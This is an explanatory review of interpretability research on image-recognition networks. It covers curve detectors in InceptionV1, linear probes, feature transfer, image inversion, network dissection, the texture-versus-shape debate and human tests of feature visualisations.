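| Patterns | 4a |
| Parts | 4b and 4c |
| Objects | 4d and 4e |

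The agreement is useful because the two methods go wrong in different ways. Gradient ascent starts from random noise, so it can't copy a dog from a photograph as a deconvnet can.

The appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes the textures in 3a and 3b as very local. The pictures become much more complex in 4a, where some contain dogs' eyes, birds, bookshelves or text. Part of this increase comes from the architecture, because 4a follows a pooling step, which makes receptive fields grow faster.

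The five names also make the stages look more separate than they are. Layer 3a, in the "textures" stage, already has units for curves, triangles and small circles, and some of the circle units respond to eyes. Layer 3b has crude detectors for very small heads. The unit that turned out to detect fur, a texture, is in the later layer 4a.

### How a curve detector works

Showing that a network makes its later features out of its earlier ones requires following the weights from one layer to the next, because the order of the pictures doesn't prove it. The most thorough attempt covers ten units in layer 3b of InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each unit at a different angle.

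The Gabor filters at the start of the chain feed the second-layer edge units, which feed units for lines and very small curves in the third layer. These third-layer units feed larger curve units in 3a. Those curve units, together with line units, provide most of the input to the ten units in 3b.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, examined the last step. A grid of 5 by 5 weights connects each curve unit in 3a to each one in 3b. When both units prefer the same angle, the positive weights in the grid themselves form a curve. When they prefer opposite angles, the weights along the curve are negative. For a 3b unit that responds to arches, the top two rows of a simplified version with invented numbers look like this, and the other three rows contain only zeros:

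```
from the 3a unit          from the 3a unit
for arches                for U-shapes

0  2  2  2  0              0 -1 -1 -1  0
2  0  0  0  2             -1  0  0  0 -1
```

Suppose an arch in the image makes the 3a arch unit respond with 10 at each of the five marked positions. This adds 5 × 2 × 10 = 100 to the 3b unit's response. A rippled texture might also excite the U-shape unit by 10 at those positions, which subtracts 50. The 3b unit therefore responds more to a single clean arch than to ripples.

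The real grids are an approximation, because a narrow intermediate stage with its own ReLU lies between the two layers. Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights through this stage and left out its ReLU, which can be misleading, as with the two-way edge detector. It is therefore important to test the account against how the units respond to images.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) ran many such tests on units that respond to curves. Images synthesised to activate these units always contained curves, even when a diversity term rewarded other patterns. When the researchers rotated photographs of curves, one unit's response faded as the next unit's grew. They also drew curves from scratch to separate the shape from everything else in a photograph. Some of these drawings produced responses 24 standard deviations above the dataset average, and changes in colour and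 brightness made little difference. Sharp corners produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corners.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of the units, number 379, had responded to them. The images with strong responses usually contained a curve at the right angle. But the unit is active in only 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and he could find no curve in many of the images that produced weak responses.

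How much of a unit's response comes from curves depends on whether we count images or add up the unit's output. If a unit responds with 5 to each of a hundred images without curves and with 500 to one image with a curve, curves account for about 1% of the images but half of the total output. Measured by output, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% for unit 379. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata had missed. They support this with pictures of the 3a features that contributed to each response, but many of those features are themselves curves, so the pictures may show curves whatever the image contains.

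Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) later tested the account of the weights more directly in *Curve Circuits*. They set all the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, using what they had learned about the trained one. Its units responded to drawn curves across a range of radii and angles much as the trained units did. The artificial version was less tolerant of colour and texture, so the account explains the response to a curve's shape better than it explains the detector's other behaviour.

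The trained units also have flaws that a designer would probably avoid. Two large ranges of angles have no dedicated unit, although some units that respond to two different angles help fill the gaps. Barely visible changes to a drawing can shift a unit's response by several standard deviations. The units also respond slightly more to curves with short lines sticking out of them, like the marks around a clock face, for reasons that remain unsettled.

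Olah and colleagues give fewer details about whole objects. They describe a car unit in layer 4c with positive weights for windows in the upper part of its filter and for wheels in the lower part. They also trace dogs' heads over several layers. Units for left-facing and right-facing heads suppress each other, and a later unit responds to both. These cases show that InceptionV1 assembles at least some objects from parts in a sensible arrangement. But Olah and colleagues chose the cases as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common this is.

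### How a label can go wrong

The deconvnet pictures suggested that one channel in Zeiler and Fergus's fifth layer responded to the grass in the background of the patches. Someone naming the channel from the patches alone would probably have looked at the foreground objects and found no pattern.

"Grass" is a better label but still a guess, because the nine patches don't show whether the channel responds to grass, the colour green, or any texture of fine upright lines. A more direct test would be to show the network the same objects in front of green card, or new objects in front of grass. The channel is also an exception to the description of layer 5 as a layer of whole objects, because grass is a texture.

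Curve unit 379 is also easy to mislabel. Many of the photographs that excite it most show clocks, and only the drawings show that a plain arc is enough. In layer 4a, a unit that looks like another curve detector actually responds to the rims of cups and pans photographed at an angle.

Programs that label units automatically make similar mistakes. One matched a unit in layer 3b with cats, although the unit seems to detect whiskers that point left. A page from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, lists automatic labels for a first layer with 96 units. Each label's score is the area where the unit's response and the labelled concept overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Only 13 units reach the threshold of 0.04, and most of their labels are colours such as "red" or textures such as "veined". One unit is labelled "sky", with a score of 0.06. A first-layer filter covers far too few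 pixels to recognise a sky, so this unit probably responds to a shade of blue or to smooth areas.

### When the features settle during training

Zeiler and Fergus also visualised randomly chosen channels at eight points in training, from the first epoch (one pass through the 1.3 million training images) to the 64th. The pictures for the lower layers settled within a few epochs, while those for the upper layers took 40 to 50. Training lasted 70 epochs and took about 12 days on one graphics processor.

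This order makes sense, because an upper filter combines the outputs of lower ones and can't settle while they are still changing. The training schedule may also have contributed. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the learning rate by hand whenever the validation error stopped falling, and smaller steps would make any layer look more settled towards the end. The pictures also measure learning only indirectly, because each one shows only the strongest activation at that point in training. A channel's responses to other images could still be changing while its picture stays the same.

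### Do transformers show the same order?

The first layers of a convolutional network can only respond to small patterns because their receptive fields are small. A vision transformer doesn't have this limit. A common version cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches, represents each patch as a list of 768 numbers, and updates these lists in 12 blocks. In each block, an attention step lets every patch take in information from every other patch, and a feed-forward step then processes each patch separately. A unit in the first block can therefore respond to the entire image. If transformers still go from simple features to complex ones, receptive fields can't be the only reason for that progression.

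Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, synthesised images for transformer units and found much the same sequence, from edges and textures through parts to objects. The method worked for feed-forward units, but for the numbers that the attention step uses to compare and combine patches, it produced mostly fine, noisy patterns in both early and late blocks. The sequence therefore describes only part of what a transformer computes.

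They also checked their labels by mapping a unit's response to each patch of a photograph. For one unit, the synthesised image looked like gravel, and the photograph that excited the unit most showed a lizard on a gravel road. The map was bright on the gravel and dark on the lizard. A similar map would have helped to check the label of the grass channel.

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) automatically labelled units in four transformers that had the same architecture but were trained differently. One learned from labelled images and another, CLIP, from captioned images. The other two, DINOv2 and MAE, were self-supervised, meaning they learned from images alone. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images, and MAE learned to fill in hidden parts of images. For each unit, a program found the images that activated it most and used CLIP to choose the best description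 from 20,000 common English words.

In all four networks, colours were the largest category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants in the late ones. The convolutional network ResNet-50 showed a similar trend. The number of different labels per layer roughly doubled between the early and late layers. In the first layer of the network trained with labels, 19 units were called "green".

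The self-supervised networks differed in some details. In MAE's middle layers, almost half of the labelled units responded to textures and materials, perhaps because filling in a missing patch often requires continuing a texture. In DINOv2, the images that most excited the units were more complex in the middle layers than in most later ones.

The labelling method affects these results. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only units whose label fitted better than the average for their layer, which left 310 to 330 of the 768 units in each layer. The labels were also limited to common English words, which exist for colours but not for a line tilted by 30 degrees. This explains why the method reports colours first and misses edges.

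*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used people rather than a fixed vocabulary to describe features. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three transformers and annotated about 200 of the resulting features per layer, 6,600 in total. In the transformer trained with labels, they again found colours and lines in the early layers and more meaningful features in later ones, such as one that responds to the foreheads of various animals.

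They also found curve features that together cover all angles. For one of these, they traced a chain from colour contrasts to lines, then to a simpler curve and finally to the upper half of a round shape. This resembles the chain in InceptionV1, although the evidence is less detailed. Unlike the 5-by-5 grids, the result doesn't show where the lines have to be, because they estimated the connections from gradients and averaged each feature over all the patches.

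Some early features reflect the transformer's design. One responds to an L-shaped corner only when the corner fits inside a single patch. A convolutional filter moves across the image in small steps, so it can detect the corner wherever it falls. Other early features in the transformer respond to a particular row or column of the image, whatever it contains.

### What "edges, then parts, then objects" leaves out

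The usual summary is based on a small share of the channels. Zeiler and Fergus's main figure shows a few dozen randomly chosen channels from the 1,280 in layers 2 to 5. This is a fair sample, but it is too small to reveal uncommon types.

Researchers have studied InceptionV1 far more. By 2020, those working on it thought they understood about 3,000 of its roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. If "early" means the first five layers, which have 1,056 units, they thought they understood only about a quarter of the units in the later layers, which supposedly detect parts and objects.

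Some well-understood units also don't fit the summary. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes early units that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. They probably help find the boundary of an object in front of a blurred background. Other units in layer 3a detect the absence of colour, using negative weights on many of the colour units before them.

A network can also recognise an object by combining its colour and shape, without first detecting its parts. The 2025 transformer study used the three most important features in each layer to trace how a network recognised a photograph of a Granny Smith apple. Features for green dominated the first six layers. Features for round shapes appeared next, then features for round fruit, and finally a feature specific to Granny Smiths.

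In the same study, people rated how easy it was to interpret features from each layer, and the middle layers generally scored lower than the early and late ones. Features in the middle layers often represented things that are hard to put into words, such as the narrow space between two objects or the point where parallel lines seem to meet.

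## Do measurements that need no unit pictures confirm the hierarchy?

It is easy to read too much into pictures of units. Researchers have also tested the hierarchy with measurements that don't need such pictures. Most of these tests use either all of a layer's features at once or only the network's outputs for altered images.

### What can a linear classifier read from each layer?

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on one layer's features while the network's own weights stay fixed. If probes on later layers are more accurate, the later features separate the categories better. Zeiler and Fergus trained probes on the two Caltech collections, using 30 images per category for Caltech-101 and 60 for Caltech-256:

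| Features from | Caltech-101 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 44.8% | 24.6% |
| Layer 2 | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| Layer 3 | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| Layer 4 | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| Layer 5 | 86.2% | 65.6% |
| Layer 7 | 85.5% | 71.7% |

Accuracy on Caltech-256 rose at every step, while on Caltech-101 it levelled off after layer 5.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, found the same trend in ResNet-50, a residual network with 16 blocks. Their probes' error in predicting the ImageNet categories was 99% at the input, 88% after the third block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the 13th and 31% after the last. They pooled each channel over the whole image, so a probe received one number per channel. Later blocks have more channels, which gives their probes an advantage but doesn't explain the whole trend. Blocks 8 to 13 all have 1,024 channels,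 and the error still fell from 77% to 51% across them.

At three places in ResNet-50, the grid of positions shrinks and the number of channels doubles. Only the last of these changes came with a large drop in error, from 51% to 41%. Otherwise the error fell gradually, which fits the idea that successive residual blocks mostly refine the same features.

Probes measure how easily a linear classifier can use a layer's information, not how much information the layer contains. Each layer computes its features from the layer before, so it cannot add information about the image, even if its probe is more accurate. In the two-way edge detector, for example, the two raw pixels already determine whether they differ, but a linear classifier can tell only after the ReLU stage.

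Part of the improvement can occur without training. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the probe error fell from 8% to 2% across layers that still had their random starting weights. Most of that drop came from the first ReLU.

We would expect accuracy to rise if the layers progress from edges to objects. But we would also expect it to rise if the late layers detected only increasingly distinctive textures, so the probes don't distinguish between these two accounts.

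### Do later layers respond less to small changes?

Zeiler and Fergus shifted, rescaled or rotated five photographs by increasing amounts and measured how far the features of each altered image were from those of the original. Small changes had a large effect on the features in layer 1 and a weaker effect on those in layer 7. In layer 7, the distance grew roughly in proportion to the amount of shifting or rescaling. The network's output was stable when an image was shifted or rescaled, but generally not when it was rotated.

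This result agrees with the greater invariance that the pictures of higher layers seemed to show. But pooling and training on shifted crops both encourage tolerance of shifts, so the result doesn't show that the higher layers recognise whole objects. The network wasn't trained on rotated copies, and it tolerated rotation poorly. Zeiler and Fergus don't report the same test on an untrained network, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from the architecture alone.

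Another of their experiments tested for object parts more directly. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each, such as the left eye. For every feature in a layer, they recorded whether covering the part raised or lowered its value. If the layer represents left eyes consistently, each feature should change in the same direction in all five photographs.

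| Covered part | Disagreement between photographs, layer 5 | Disagreement, layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| Left eye | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| Nose | 0.079 | 0.069 |
| Random part of the dog | 0.107 | 0.073 |

In layer 5, covering an eye or the nose had a more consistent effect than covering a random part of the picture. In layer 7 the difference nearly disappeared, and Zeiler and Fergus suggest that this layer may do more to tell breeds apart. The layer 5 result supports the idea that layer 5 represents parts, but it comes from only five pictures. The eyes also lie in similar positions in all five, and because layer 5 features are tied to positions in the image, this alone could make some of the changes agree.

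### Which layers are useful for a different task?

If early layers detect edges and late layers detect particular objects, the early features should work for almost any set of photographs and the late ones should not. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tested this in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They split ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into halves A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They then copied the first few layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to recognise the categories in B.

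Accuracy could drop because the copied features are too specific to A, or because the new upper layers fail to learn to work with the frozen lower ones. To separate these causes, Yosinski and colleagues also copied and froze layers from the B network and retrained the rest on B. Those features already suit the task, so any drop must come from the difficulty of retraining.

With one or two copied layers, accuracy was almost the same as for the original B network, which got 62.5% of the images right. With more copied layers, the transferred networks did worse, but so did the B-to-B control, especially when the cut came after layer 4 or 5. Most of the drop at layers 3 to 5 occurred because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training, and the new layers could not recover this fit on their own. At layers 6 and 7 the control recovered, and most of the drop came from features specific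 to A.

Accuracy after transfer depends on how different the tasks are. When A contained man-made things and B natural ones, accuracy was down 25% by the last transferred layer, compared with 8% for the random halves. Features from the distant task were still better than random ones. With three or more layers of random filters, accuracy was close to chance, although Yosinski and colleagues think better settings might have helped.

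This is good evidence that features become more specific with depth, because the control rules out the main alternative explanation. It does not show what the features detect.

In another version of the experiment, Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers keep learning on B. Accuracy was then 1.6 points higher on average than for a network trained on B from the start. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) showed that such gains can come from something other than the features learned on A. They cut images into blocks and shuffled them, in the extreme case pixel by pixel, which destroys every edge and shape. They then compared networks that started from ImageNet weights with networks that started from random ones.

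For photographs and clip art, the advantage of the ImageNet weights shrank as the blocks got smaller, as it should if the networks reuse visual features. For quick line drawings, it did not shrink. Even with shuffled pixels, the ImageNet weights made training faster, which Neyshabur and colleagues attribute to low-level statistics, such as the overall distribution of pixel values. This finding weakens the case for feature reuse when all the layers keep learning. It matters less for the tests with frozen layers, where the new layers have to use the old features as they are.

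Neyshabur and colleagues also found evidence for the trend with depth. They retrained an ImageNet network on chest X-rays and compared its features with the originals, using a similarity score for whole layers. The score fell steadily from 0.62 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last group of layers, so the late features had changed the most.

### How much of the image does each layer keep?

Another way to study a layer is to reconstruct the image from its features. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, did this for HOG, SIFT and every layer of a copy of AlexNet. For an original image x<sub>0</sub> with the representation Φ(x<sub>0</sub>), their program looks for

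x* = arg min<sub>x</sub> [ |Φ(x) − Φ(x<sub>0</sub>)|² / |Φ(x<sub>0</sub>)|² + λR(x) ]

Like activation maximisation, the search starts from noise and uses gradients, but it optimises the match to all the features of a layer instead of the activation of one unit. R(x) penalises extreme pixel values and large differences between neighbouring pixels. Unlike a deconvnet, the program receives no switches or other records from the lower layers, so any detail specific to the photograph must come from the features being inverted.

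To compute gradients for HOG and SIFT, Mahendran and Vedaldi rewrote both as convolutional networks with fixed filters. The same program could then invert designed and learned features:

| Representation | Average error |
|---|---|
| HOG | 28.1% |
| HOG, with gradients shared between neighbouring direction bins | 10.7% |
| SIFT on a regular grid | 10.9% |
| Network, convolutional layer 1 | 10.0% |
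| Network, convolutional layer 5 | 25.7% |
| Network, layer 7 | 17.1% |
| Network, final class scores | 8.5% |

The error is the distance between the features of the reconstruction and those of the original, divided by the typical distance between the features of two different images. It does not measure whether the pictures look alike. For example, if a representation keeps only the sum of two pixels, reconstructing (3, 7) as (10, 0) gives an error of zero. The final class scores have the lowest error in the table, but their reconstructions look much less like the original than those from the first layer. The errors also depend on the penalty, which Mahendran and Vedaldi made stronger for later layers to get clearer pictures. With the weakest penalty, the error for convolutional layer 5 was only 12.6%.

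The reconstructions are more informative. Those from all five convolutional layers were recognisable copies of the photograph, though they got fuzzier at deeper layers. Those from the fully connected layers contained similar parts in a different arrangement. For example, the reconstructions of a flamingo showed several flamingos, or pieces of them, at different positions and sizes. SIFT gave sharper pictures than HOG even when the two had similar errors, which Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute to HOG's heavier normalisation of blocks.

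The fifth convolutional layer, whose units appear to respond to whole objects in the single-unit pictures, still contains much of the photograph's detail. The designed and learned features differ less in how much they keep than the usual account of the hierarchy might suggest. The large loss of information about position comes later, in the fully connected layers. But inversion shows only what a layer contains, and later layers may ignore much of it. The result also depends on the penalty. When the penalty was much weaker, the program still matched the features of the deepest layers accurately, but the images barely resembled anything natural.

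The method needs gradients, so it can't invert local binary patterns, which change in jumps. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) instead trains a separate network to reconstruct the image, and applies this approach to local binary patterns as well as HOG, SIFT and AlexNet.

### Why did a HOG detector mistake a bus for a chair?

Inversion can also help explain a system's mistakes. In 2013, Vondrick and colleagues introduced HOGgles, a method for inverting HOG. It learns pairs, each containing a piece of a HOG descriptor and the matching image patch. To invert a new descriptor, it writes the descriptor as a weighted sum of the learned HOG pieces, then adds up the matching patches using the same weights.

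In *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), researchers inverted the worst false alarms of a leading HOG-based detector. Some were hard to understand from the photographs, such as the chair detector's response to buses and the person detector's response to cherries. In the inverted pictures, though, the false alarms looked very much like real chairs and people. The researchers concluded that HOG had removed the details that distinguish the false alarms from real objects, so a better classifier or more training data would probably not fix these errors.

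In one test, people did the detector's job using only inverted HOG pictures, with 25 people judging each window. They did about as well as the detector on cars, slightly better on chairs and slightly worse on people. Cats left the most room for improvement. When people saw the original photographs of chairs, they were almost perfect.

The gap between photographs and inverted pictures suggests that HOG discards a lot of useful information, but it probably exaggerates the loss because HOGgles also loses some of what HOG keeps. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's comparison, HOGgles had an error of 66.2%, against 28.1% for their own method. A perfect classifier working on the HOG numbers might therefore do better than people looking at these pictures.

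### Counting detectors for colours, textures, parts and objects

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured the hierarchy by labelling units automatically. They collected images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each of more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they marked the positions where its response was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the pixels marked for each concept. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the overlap is more than 4% of the total area the two cover, the same measure and threshold as for the MIT labels of first-layer units.

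In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more object and part detectors appeared in the fifth. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used a similar method, with the top 1% of responses, and gives exact counts for two late layers of a 16-layer VGG network trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and ski resorts.

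| Different concepts with a detector | Layer 11 | Layer 13 (last convolutional) |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 28 | 51 |
| Parts | 25 | 22 |
| Materials | 9 | 12 |
| Colours | 8 | 8 |

Object detectors were most varied in the last convolutional layer, and part detectors were most varied two layers earlier. This matches the expected order, although the two layers differ much more in the variety of their object detectors than in the variety of their part detectors.

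The threshold is lenient. If a unit is active on 1,000 pixels and dogs cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels gives 77/1,923 = 0.04, so the unit can count as a dog detector even though about 92% of its active pixels lie outside the dogs. The labels are also less reliable in early layers. Among units that people found interpretable, raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels in the first layer and 71% in the fifth, compared with 82% and 91% of the labels written by people. The set of concepts had too few simple patterns to describe most early units well.

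A layer with a low count of detected concepts may still contain information about the others. When Bau and colleagues replaced the units of AlexNet's fifth layer with random mixtures of them, the number of different concepts detected fell by 80%. The mixtures contained the same information, so a probe could have done as well with them as with the original units.

Experiments on the scene network give stronger evidence that it builds scenes out of objects. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. The network told ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy, which fell to 64.0% with those four units set to zero and to 53.5% with the 20 most important units removed. Guessing gives 50%. Removing the 20 units only reduced accuracy across all 365 kinds of scene from 53.3% to 52.6%.

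The labels are based on where a unit responds, so they don't identify which property of the object it detects. One unit in the scene network overlapped best with aeroplanes. It also separated ImageNet's aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, although the network had never been given a label for aeroplanes. The unit might still be responding to the outline of a plane, to smooth metal or to a row of small windows.

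### Can a network recognise objects without their overall shape?

According to the usual account, networks combine edges into parts and parts into the shape of a whole object. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that can't do this. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which filters that cover a single position replace many of the 3-by-3 filters, so the receptive fields stay small. A BagNet computes features h<sub>p</sub> for each small patch p and scores a category c as

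s<sub>c</sub> = average over all patches of (w<sub>c</sub> · h<sub>p</sub>)

The average ignores where the patches are, as a bag of visual words does. Five separate wheels would therefore count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would.

With patches 17 pixels wide, a BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5% on ImageNet, about the same as AlexNet. With patches of 33 pixels, about 15% of the image's width, it reached 87.6%, compared with about 93% for a standard ResNet-50. The BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by patches showing fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to pose with their catch.

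BagNets show that a network can do well on ImageNet without using overall shape. Brendel and Bethge ran two tests of whether ordinary networks work the same way. In one, they scrambled photographs with a program that keeps local patterns but destroys the layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled images much harder to recognise. The program doesn't work for ResNets, so Brendel and Bethge couldn't repeat the test on those networks.

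They also covered several separate patches of an image, one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the effect of covering distant patches together equals the sum of their separate effects. This was nearly true of VGG-16 when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks deviated more from this sum, so they seem to combine information over larger distances.

### The dispute over texture and shape

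Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, put shape and texture in conflict. They used a program that redraws one image in the style of another to make 1,280 pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks then chose among 16 categories:

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
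| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages leave out every answer that matched neither the shape nor the texture. If a network names the shape for 20 images, the texture for 60 and something else for 20, its shape score is 20/80, or 25%. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

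The same architecture can learn to prefer shape over texture if it is trained on different images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. Without further training, it also had a top-5 accuracy of 82.6% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, whereas a ResNet-50 trained on the ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% on the repainted ones.

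In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make three objections to the conflict test. The "textures" also contain colours and small shapes. They fill the background as well as the object, so a network receives more evidence for the texture than for the shape. And people answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged them to go by shape. Burgert and colleagues also argue that a forced choice shows which cue a network follows when the two conflict, but not how much it needs each cue in an ordinary photograph.

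They instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the tiles, and weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 tiles | Shuffled, 6 × 6 tiles | Smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
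| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Shuffling small tiles did by far the most damage to the basic ResNet-50. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape (the shape of small parts) and have no inherent bias towards texture.

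But the two treatments differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, smoothing leaves about 52% of the texture in an image, while shuffling 6 × 6 tiles leaves only about 18% of the shape. The damage from shuffling would probably stand out less if the smoothing filter removed as much texture as shuffling removes shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that neither treatment completely removes the cue it targets, and that shuffling adds artificial edges between tiles.

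The results also fit a network that looks only at small patches, like a BagNet. The tiles are about 75 pixels wide in the 3 × 3 grid and 37 in the 6 × 6 grid. About 44% of 33-pixel patches would lie entirely within one large tile, but only about 3% within one small tile. Shuffling the small tiles would therefore break up nearly all the patches such a network uses, even if it made no use of overall shape.

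Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of texture. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as any region with uniform statistics, so a picture filled with bottles is a "bottle texture". Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape. Under either definition, the older networks relied heavily on small patterns and were less able than people to use the overall outline, contrary to what the description of late layers as object detectors suggests.

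Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of image. Networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images more on colour.

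## Do the pictures show how a network handles ordinary images?

Activation maximisation synthesises an image to excite a unit as strongly as possible. Most photographs that a network receives in ordinary use excite the unit far less. The synthesised pictures help explain a network only if we can learn from them how its units respond to photographs. Some researchers have tested this by asking people to predict a unit's responses, and others by comparing the activations that synthesised pictures and photographs produce.

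### Can people predict a unit's response?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested people on one channel of InceptionV1 at a time. One side of the screen showed nine reference images that excited the channel strongly, and the other showed nine that it responded to least. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, and the participant had to choose the one that excited the channel strongly. To make this as easy as possible, the researchers took the two photographs from opposite ends of the channel's range of responses.

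The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with references made by the synthesis method of Olah and colleagues, and 92% of the time with photographs as references. Without references, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average.

Photographs also did better in a second experiment with 23 people. With a single reference image, accuracy was 65% for a synthesised picture and 73% for a photograph. People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than the others. Hand-picked channels that looked easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than random ones.

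*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, measures the usefulness of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. The synthesised pictures raised people's accuracy by about 32 points and the photographs by about 42. The pictures contain information about how units respond to photographs, at least at the extremes, but dataset examples contain more and are much easier to produce.

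The task may favour photographs, though. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) point out in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that if a unit responds to feathers, the photographs that excite it most will probably show birds. Someone who has seen nine photographs of birds can pick the new photograph with a bird in it without knowing whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky. A synthesised picture should contain only the feathers. Any advantage this gives ought to appear when people have to judge which part of a photograph the unit responds to.

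Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed such a test in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit, made two copies, and covered part of each with a 90-by-90-pixel square. In one copy they placed the square where it reduced the unit's response most, and in the other where the response stayed highest. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more. The units came from nine layers of InceptionV1, and 50 people did the task with each kind of reference image.

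| Reference images | Two different photographs | Two covered copies of one photograph |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthesised pictures | 82% | 67% |
| Dataset examples | 92% | 66–67% |

Synthesised pictures raised accuracy by only seven points in the new test, and dataset examples did about as well. Showing both kinds together gave no clear improvement, nor did blurring all but the most important patch of the photographs. Two simple rules that use no reference images reached 63%. One was to choose the copy that left the main object uncovered, and the other was to choose the one where the square hid the plainer area. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher.

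But the square is about 40% as wide as the network's input, so it will often hide a dog's eye together with much of its face. The test therefore can't detect fine distinctions, such as eye versus face, where a synthesised picture should help most. The result may also depend on the method and the network, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar occlusion test with 174 participants in which the kind of picture and the choice of network both affected accuracy.

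### Do newer networks or newer pictures help?

In a 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues returned to the choice between two different photographs to compare nine networks. More than 1,900 people judged 767 units. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million captioned images. With dataset examples, people scored about 80% on every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. People scored lower with synthesised pictures than with dataset examples on all nine.

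The researchers adjusted the synthesis for each unit, so settings that suited only InceptionV1 are an unlikely explanation. However, a strong diversity term can add patterns that the unit doesn't respond to, and this may have happened here because the researchers used the strongest term whose pictures still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph.

They then made the task harder for two versions of ResNet-50 by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of the unit's responses. Such a photograph excites the unit more than 99% of ImageNet training images do, but about 13,000 images excite it even more. Accuracy with dataset examples dropped sharply, and accuracy with synthesised pictures fell almost to chance. People therefore seem able to apply what they learn from the pictures to only a very small share of photographs.

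Even the scores on the easier task probably overstate how well people understood the units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated this task with dataset examples but replaced the nine photographs that most excited the unit with nine from the middle of its ranking. The replacements contained almost no information about what the unit responds to, yet people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could do this by elimination. If the reference photographs that least excite the unit show corn and one of the new photographs does too, the other is probably the answer.

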